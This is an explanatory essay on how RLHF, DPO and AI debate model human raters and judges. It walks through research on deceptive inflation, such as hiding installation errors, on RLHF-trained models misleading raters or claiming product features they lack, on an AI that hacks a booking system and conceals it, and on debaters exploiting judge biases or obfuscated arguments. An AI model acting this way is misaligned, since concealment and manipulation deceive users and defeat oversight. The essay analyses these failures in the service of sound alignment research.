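DPO trains the language model on this expression directly. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become, and it makes the same assumption about raters.

### What the model knows and what earns a reward

The formula leaves out much of what the language model has learned about raters. The model's training text describes many people who skim, trust a confident tone or approve work they can't check. The models that Pilli and Nallur tested could predict some biased choices from the preceding conversation.

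Anca Dragan, who co-authored the papers that introduced assistance games and the off-switch game, described the resulting problem in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Dragan had earlier worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone valued it. By 2024, a language model like Google's Gemini could infer that the person probably cared about the cards. Dragan now worried that developers can't extract this knowledge and make it the target of training. They train on a reward model built from human feedback, so an action can earn a high score even when the language model can predict that people would disapprove of it.

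In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, which they wouldn't have done if they had known about the hack. In a variant, the AI doesn't tell the user that the restaurant is full and persuades them that they would rather eat somewhere else.

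Suppose the person would prefer "the restaurant is full" to the stolen table by 3 points if they knew all the facts, but prefers the reservation by 2 points based on what they can see. The reward model learns to score the stolen table 2 points higher. The language model may have accurate information about what happened to the other customer, but this information doesn't affect the score.

This looks like the two-model agent, with the language model's knowledge as P and the Bradley–Terry formula as Q, but the two-model agent uses both as beliefs. It gives someone heroin because it infers from Q that their "yes" will mean they like it. A language model in RLHF doesn't have to believe that a thumbs up means the person got what they wanted. Its beliefs about the person can be entirely correct, because the formula is part of the developers' training procedure, which makes high-scoring behaviour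 more likely. The conflict is therefore between the language model's knowledge and what it is rewarded for.

Better knowledge therefore doesn't resolve the conflict and can make it worse, because a model that understands raters well is also better able to win approval it doesn't deserve. Dragan adds that a model that believed people wanted the outcome would have no reason to hide it, so people would have plenty of chances to correct the model. If the model knows they would object, it can keep scoring highly only while they don't find out, so training rewards concealment.

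The two-model agent also has a motive to influence what it will later learn. In the simplest version of RLHF, developers finish collecting comparisons before they train the language model, so the language model can't change the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that in practice, developers repeat the process in stages. If raters judge the latest model's answers at each stage, misleading answers can shape the next reward model.

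In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what a model knows and what it tells people. They used a simulated shop in which a customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. The AI assistant has a table of product details that lists the feature as present or absent, or leaves it out. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

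| What the assistant's table contained | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that RLHF had made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had confused the model about it. Answer probabilities are a rough measure of belief, and the model was small even for 2025. The training also made this failure likely, because it rewarded satisfaction before customers could discover what they had bought. Within those limits, the experiment shows quite directly that a model can keep its knowledge while training changes how it uses that knowledge.

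### Raters who see only part of what happened

The restaurant customer misjudges the AI because the screen shows only the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from people in this position. In their model, the AI's behaviour produces a full sequence of events, s, but the rater sees only an observation, o. The rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and then applies the Boltzmann formula to the value they expect under that belief:

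apparent value of o = Σₛ B(s | o) × (true value of s)

Standard RLHF has no term for the rater's belief about what the AI did. It treats how good the AI's actions look to the rater as how good they really are, so it trains the AI to do whatever looks best to the rater.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time and success is worth 6. A failure is worth −4 if the error appears in the log and −6 if the AI hides it, since the user then has to hunt for the problem. Skipping the installation is worth 0. On average, an attempt with visible errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. But a rater who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the AI skipped the installation or hid a failure. If they think a hidden failure is 10% likely, the empty log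 seems worth −0.6, and the attempt with hidden errors seems worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7. RLHF then trains the AI to hide its errors. The rater would have to think a hidden failure more than two-thirds likely before the attempt with visible errors looked better. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the AI stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion they had predicted from their theory.

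A rater can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, but the AI can add a long record of its work that the user would prefer not to read. If the rater tends to assume that no trace means the AI did nothing, RLHF trains the AI to produce the long record. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

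The first kind of failure, deceptive inflation, occurs when raters overestimate the AI's results more than they would overestimate those of the best possible AI. The second, overjustification, occurs when the AI sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate its results less. The paper proves that any policy RLHF prefers that isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF doesn't prefer. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The RLHF policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. The theorem also covers DPO.

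### Experiments with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes real people worse at spotting mistakes. Thirty-five people judged an AI's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared the judgements before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task.

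| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. Wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and wrong programs became harder to read while passing the tests people wrote for them. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the newer ones, so the raters hadn't become careless.

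Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and weakened it considerably. They found that the original code had cut the passages so short that in roughly 87% of cases the AI couldn't have worked out the answer, and that the reward models never saw the passage. They reran the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the AI's score no longer improved at the expense of the truth. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human raters.

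Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and they noted that popular training software commonly truncates text. The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what RLHF does when everyone has the information they need. But raters often lack that information, and a reward model that can't see the passage resembles the rater who sees only the log. This reading still needs some caution, because the newer language model with shortened passages stayed near chance without becoming less accurate.

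Raters may also lack a settled preference to report. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the rejected answer as their choice. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may have no real preference about things like routine greetings. Both results make it harder to treat a comparison as a noisy report of a fixed value, though neither shows that the original choices were wrong.

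Wu also trained reward models on data in which a known share of the preferences had been reversed. Reversing 16% halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. Accuracy at predicting preferences fell little at first, by 0.9 percentage points when 10% were reversed.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why accuracy is a poor warning of errors in the preference data. If raters prefer the better answer 90% of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores is 2.2. If a random 30% of the records are reversed, only 66% of them favour the better answer and the gap shrinks to 0.66. The better answer still has the higher score, so a test that checks only which score is higher doesn't detect the change. Random reversals don't change the order until they reach half of the data, but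 a mistake that most raters share changes it at once. Real mistakes probably fall between these extremes. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the answers were closest, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

### When raters reward the means

A reward model can go wrong even if raters see everything and make no mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that knows her reason can cook more vegetables in the first case or look for healthier ice cream in the second. An assistant that learns only from her choice may mistake her belief about health for a taste for vegetables.

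This can happen whenever people compare short clips of an AI's behaviour. The standard formula assumes that people judge each clip by adding up the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip leads, and favour clips that leave the AI better placed to earn rewards later. They prove that if every comparison is between two single moves from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the situations, then with unlimited data the reward model will learn each situation's value, which includes everything people expect to follow, instead of its reward.

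Their main example has three situations. The AI waits in an ordinary state until it can move on, passes through an unpleasant step and reaches a goal, after which it returns to waiting. If each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in fifteen and the goal is worth 20, the figures are as follows:

| | True reward | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Unpleasant step | −1 | 16.8 |
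| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

A full cycle takes 17 moves on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per move. Under the learned scores, the same cycle earns 2.1 per move, but staying at the unpleasant step earns 16.8 per move. The AI therefore stays there permanently and actually earns −1 per move, the worst possible result. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the reward model scored the step at 2 and everything else correctly, staying there would earn 2 per move and completing the cycle only 1.3.

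Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, apparently because the reward model rewarded it for getting closer to the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists might rightly prefer sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for one minute, as a step towards resisting it for longer. An AI that learned to value the minute itself could repeat that exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming to sessions.

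The exact proof applies to very short clips. With longer clips, the reward model learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues don't expect real reward models to match their definition exactly. The problem is severe only when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but some step towards it is easy to repeat and has little worth of its own. Many tasks that people want finished once seem to fit this.

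### Repairs and what they leave fixed

Measuring β instead of assuming it can improve the formula. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated a separate β for comparisons, demonstrations and decisions to stop a robot. They gave people a known goal, measured how reliably those people pursued it, and used the resulting β to interpret feedback about unknown goals. With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β. It also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not with those who were too optimistic. In a study with seven real users, the estimate helped with demonstrations, which were difficult to give, and did no harm with comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly.

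Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone who can't measure β to guess low, because assuming too much rationality makes a system overconfident, as in the café example. The method still fixes the shape of the formula, and no positive β can turn a shared preference for confident wrong answers into evidence against them. Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for individual judgements that look biased, which has the same limit. Setting β to 0 makes the system ignore a judgement, but doesn't make it count that judgement in favour of the answer the rater rejected. Measuring β also requires people to adopt someone else's goal for a while, which is easier in a game than in a conversation about what they value.

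*PEBS* (2026) estimates how each rater uses the scale and pulls these estimates towards the group's, which corrects differences between raters but not errors they all make. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts with a reward model that relies on surface cues, calculates how each training comparison affects this reliance, and retrains the model with new weights on the comparisons. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, and its users must decide beforehand which behaviour to correct. That decision is a normative assumption, because a cue such as politeness could be a distraction or part of what makes an answer good.

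Dragan recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about the reward function instead of settling on one best estimate. This would help where training leaves a question open, for example whether people who like a little persuasion would also like a lot. Dragan acknowledges that uncertainty doesn't help with systematically biased feedback, which still leads the system to wrong conclusions.

Developers can also give raters more information. *RLHS* (2025) shows raters a simulation of what happens after the AI gives advice, before they judge that advice. In the simulated shop, this would mean telling customers whether the product had the feature they wanted. In three advisory tasks and experiments with people, the method served users better than immediate feedback did, and users remained highly satisfied. The method keeps the same human model and tries to make it more accurate by changing what people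 know. It works only to the extent that the simulation includes the consequences that matter, and the paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss them in long, complicated processes.

When raters can't see everything, the system could take account of what they believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four. A version that knew the raters' exact beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to suppress errors, so the raters' comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that greatly overvalues installation with errors suppressed therefore fits the comparisons as well as the true one does.

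Specifying a belief about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic outside such small examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes describing beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment, raters watching video of a simulated hand sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if it was holding the ball. A system that correctly models the raters as believing the hand had grasped the ball can attribute their approval to grasping.

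The system can then solve for how much raters value each feature, provided their beliefs vary enough. If they thought the hand was holding the ball in every clip where they thought it was near the ball, the system could learn only the combined value of holding and being near. Lang and Forré must also assume that the system knows which features people care about, how these features relate to events, and what people believe after each observation. They relax this assumption by allowing a broader model that can represent everything the true one can, and suggest building it from the internal representations of a large language model. This would bring some of the AI's knowledge of people into Q, but the proposal is theoretical. It also still assumes that raters correctly evaluate what they believe they saw, so it can correct for a rater who approves a grasp that never happened, but not for one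 who approves something they saw clearly and would later regret.

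## What does debate assume about its human judge?

The restaurant customer gave a thumbs up because nobody told them that the AI had taken someone else's table. Debate adds a second AI that has a reason to tell them. Irving and colleagues describe the game for answering questions:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
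4. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them more likely to win.

Suppose two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears everything that could be said about both places, and relies on each AI to raise whatever would hurt the other's case most. Developers usually train one model to play both sides. After training, they can use its opening answer without running a debate.

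Debate's human model, Q, is the rule that the winner was right, rather than a formula for human behaviour. The rule is reliable only if, with this particular judge, refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

### A debater who knows the judge's weak spot

Suppose a judge recognises a sound rebuttal 90% of the time in general, but only 40% of the time when the rebuttal depends on base rates, meaning how common something is. Say a disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. One debater claims that a person who tests positive is probably ill. The other correctly replies that the chance is only about 9%, because most positive results come from the much larger number of healthy people. The judge accepts this reply 40%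 of the time, so the false claim wins 60% of the time.

An honest debater can expect to win about half its debates against an equally good honest opponent. Training therefore discourages an ordinary lie, which wins 10% of the time, but favours a false base-rate claim, which wins 60%.

Such claims are rare at first, but this helps little because the debaters choose what to argue about. If 2% of rebuttals in ordinary debates depend on base rates, a test on those debates would show the judge recognising 89% of sound rebuttals. Once the debaters have learned to bring in base rates wherever they can, the judge recognises closer to 40%. The debaters might know about this weakness from their general training, as part of their world model, P, or find it by trial and error. Either way, the rule that rewards them doesn't account for the weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026)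 predicts the same problem in research done by AI agents, where optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The opponent can know the judge's weakness too, which is debate's main advantage over training a single AI on human ratings. The opponent could ask the judge to picture 1,000 people. Ten are ill, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill. If the judge follows this explanation 90% of the time, the false claim wins only 10% of the time and training discourages it. Any explanation that succeeds more than half the time would make the lie a losing strategy against an honest opponent.

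The repair fails if no honest reply persuades the judge. The judge may already be convinced that medical tests are reliable. Irving and colleagues worry about "belief bias", the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. They also point out that a rebuttal may need premises that both AIs accept but the judge does not. The explanation may be longer than the rules allow, or the opponent may know that a claim is false but be unable to find the error. Training rewards the opponent for winning, so if a misleading reply works better on this judge than a sound one, the opponent learns to mislead as well.

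Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to get better verdicts, including training judges, giving more weight to good ones and taking a majority vote. Voting works well against errors that judges make separately. If three judges each independently recognise a sound rebuttal 90% of the time, the majority recognises it 97% of the time. But if each recognises it 40% of the time, the majority does so 35% of the time, and the false base-rate claim wins 65% of its debates instead of 60%.

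### What the proofs require of the judge

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer problems in the class P. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can answer problems in the larger class NP. If two AIs debate for a number of rounds that can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can answer problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

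For example, two AIs might debate how many prime numbers there are below a million. One AI states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and the first AI splits it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality, instead of testing a million numbers.

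The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. A liar can add one to the total, and the honest opponent's correct challenges will lead to 91, where the judge will uphold the lie. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper, finds that a judge has to inspect very little of a debate's transcript. This saves human time, but makes more depend on each judgement.

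The assumption about the debaters is also doubtful. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When debaters are limited, an honest one can lose even if the judge has no bias. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

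In the simplest example, the debaters discuss whether a huge number has any prime factors. It does, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so one of those statements must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could find the factors. The dishonest debater then claims that the honest proof also contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If the dishonest argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

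Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through this example, because the two arguments look so different. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. To decide such a debate correctly, the judge would have to know whether the honest debater should have been able to find a flaw if there was one, and the debaters may have no way to demonstrate their abilities.

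*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem for a narrower class of questions. In one version, the first AI writes out its whole chain of reasoning, the second points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. The number of human checks stays the same however long the chain is. The method requires that people could check the whole chain given enough time, and that both AIs can predict human judgements very accurately.

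In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, it predicts that 75% of people would say there is such a flaw. If the other AI objects, human raters examine the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The debaters' knowledge of the judge is useful here, but the right answer is now defined as whatever people would conclude. If a study ignores base rates and only 40% of raters notice, an AI that predicts 40% is counted as exactly right. The proof allows for some randomness in people's answers, provided that small differences don't add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

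Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, allows more kinds of argument. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find a hidden flaw because it only judges how likely each smaller claim is to be true. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the method works when the breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims don't overturn the main one. It guarantees honest answers to all but a small fraction of questions.

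Li and colleagues' own protocol does give a guarantee for each question. It lets the second AI win by showing that the first AI's argument is too fragile. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most published papers support it. If the first AI says 50 out of 99 do, a single mistake would reverse the result, so the argument is too fragile. If it says two-thirds do and the claim is false, it must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Those papers are all on its list of supportive ones, so checking a random paper from that list exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time.

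Stability protects against flaws that a debater hides in an argument, but the judge still has to be right about the paper they examine. If an opponent could predict which sound paper the judge would wrongly reject, it could win by choosing that paper. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory treats human judgement as a black box, which a protocol can consult without any information about how it works. They prove that no protocol of this kind can find the flaw with substantially fewer questions than theirs. To do better, designers would have to build in assumptions about how people judge, and those assumptions would be a human model.

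*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, attempts this with very few assumptions. It supposes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, and that nobody knows which. The second AI may then overrule the judge on any set of up to 1% of the questions. If a claim survives this, its support doesn't depend on any small group of human answers.

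It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should refer to. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask almost entirely about that 1%, as in the base-rate example. A reader also asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply suggested checking judges against larger teams with more time and expertise, or raising the allowance until the AI stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. The reply admits that the second method sets the allowance by whether the AI can still make progress, not by what is safe.

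### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments, debaters could show the judge evidence that was hard to fake. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate helped. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Part of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from the judge becoming better at assessing arguments.

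Newer studies start with judges who hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 percentage points, whereas a single AI arguing for one answer lowered it by 1.3 points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic.

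| Who decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person who heard a single AI argue for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group that read a debate and voted, with confident members counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

These are real gains, and it is encouraging that a one-sided argument didn't produce them. But when people judged alone, the false side still won 42% of debates. The debaters also hadn't been trained against these judges, so their false arguments were probably weaker than those that training would have selected for success. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful signal. Group discussion added nothing to what people had learned from reading the debate.

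Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can exploit a human judge's biases. They had language models generate 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits and, in most of them, rewrite one side's arguments to target one bias. Each rewrite either added length, added jargon, introduced logical fallacies or relied on information that the judge had seen early on. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewrites moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever side was right. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually.

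Speaking order mattered about as much as the strongest of these. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about six debates in ten, whether it was right or wrong. Developers can cancel this effect by swapping the order, but they can't correct a bias nobody has noticed.

The experiment probably overstates how well such tricks would work against a trained opponent, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged, so it couldn't point out the trick. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A warning from the opponent might therefore help, although people who notice manipulation may just be better judges. But the experiment may understate the danger in another way, because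 the researchers told the language models which kinds of manipulation to use, while a debater in training could try thousands and keep the ones that work.

Judges' own knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which people successfully supervised AI answers and concluded that some of the success probably came from people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

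### Debaters who are better at persuasion than people

When debate was new, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. Language models have since become better than people at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

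The people in these conversations had no second AI pointing out what the first had left out. In a debate, both sides have the same persuasive skill, so the outcome depends on whether that skill helps true claims more than false ones, which the study did not measure. The study suggests that the AI's advantage came from producing more information more quickly, because coached human experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A debater that overwhelms the judge with details may win before the judge can check any of them, so a limit on length may help honest arguments.

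### When a trained model replaces the judge

People can't read every debate in a training run, so Irving and colleagues expected developers to train a model to predict human verdicts and let it decide most debates. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging should be easier than debating, and that developers could test it by showing some debates to both the model and a person. But a model that copies human judges perfectly also copies their mistakes, as a reward model copies its raters' mistakes. It can even make those mistakes more often than people do. If it always returns the most likely human verdict, the false base-rate claim that won 60% of the time with people now wins every time.

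Developers can instead use an ordinary language model as the judge, but then its weaknesses matter as well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

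This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge during training, but the result depended on a length limit. In early runs without a limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

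Debate's benefit to a model judge depends on how the judge uses the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did much less checking after receiving criticism. A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

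Model judges can be better or worse than people. In the study of COVID-19 claims, language models given the profiles and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The advocate's skill can also affect a model's verdict. In *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Legal Futures reports a test of 20 AI systems judging legal cases, in which the more capable advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average.

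*Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling the human judge's errors explicitly. It uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true claims from false ones from their general tendency to say "true". Developers could use such a model to correct verdicts or to train debaters against known biases. To measure the errors, they would need debates with known answers, as in the detective stories and mathematics problems, but a debate about what someone values has no independently known answer.

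## Can behaviour alone reveal both a person's values and their mistakes?

Nobody has a verified record of what a person values, but an AI could in principle collect any amount of data on their behaviour. A designer who distrusts fixed human models might therefore have the AI infer the person's values and mistakes together from that data. Christiano's "easy" goal inference problem is the most favourable case for this plan, because the AI starts with a complete lookup table of what the person would do.

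The table covers far more than anyone could record, including what the person would do in countries they have never visited and what they would say about their values after reflecting for a year. But it lists only actions, so the AI still has to decide which of them are errors. Christiano also considered a person in a toy universe who makes only simple decisions, and thought the problem was still very hard. Working out what the human brain is optimising probably wouldn't help, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which people don't want an AI to pursue for them.

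### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so p contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. They assume the AI already knows the person's policy π and how the environment works. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and those values would do exactly what this person does.

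The theorem has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

The first half is true because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if some reward function leads it to that policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and the only planners it rules out are those that could never produce it.

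Suppose someone can have tea or coffee every morning and always picks tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Value of tea minus value of coffee | Predicted choice | What an AI should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | Picks the better drink | +1 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational tea-hater | Picks the worse drink | −1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | Picks tea whatever its value | 0 | Tea | Either |

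If the person's values can take only these three forms, there are eight possible planners, because each planner assigns tea or coffee to each form. That makes 24 pairs of planner and reward function. Twelve of them predict tea, four for each reward function. An AI that began by treating all 24 pairs as equally likely would give each reward function a probability of one third, and would still do so however many times it saw the person drink tea.

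Asking the person doesn't settle the question, because their answer is also in the lookup table. A tea-hater whose speech works against their interests, as their choices do, will say that they love tea. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. In the tea example, the procedure serves tea equally often in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one. According to the paper, direct and reliable statements of preference would distinguish the worlds, but calling the statements reliable is already an assumption about the planner.

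The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. It depends on β multiplied by a value, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The office worker who takes the lift 70% of the time could prefer it by 0.85 with β = 1, or prefer the stairs by 0.85 with β = −1. Designers rule out the second reading by allowing only positive values of β, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data.

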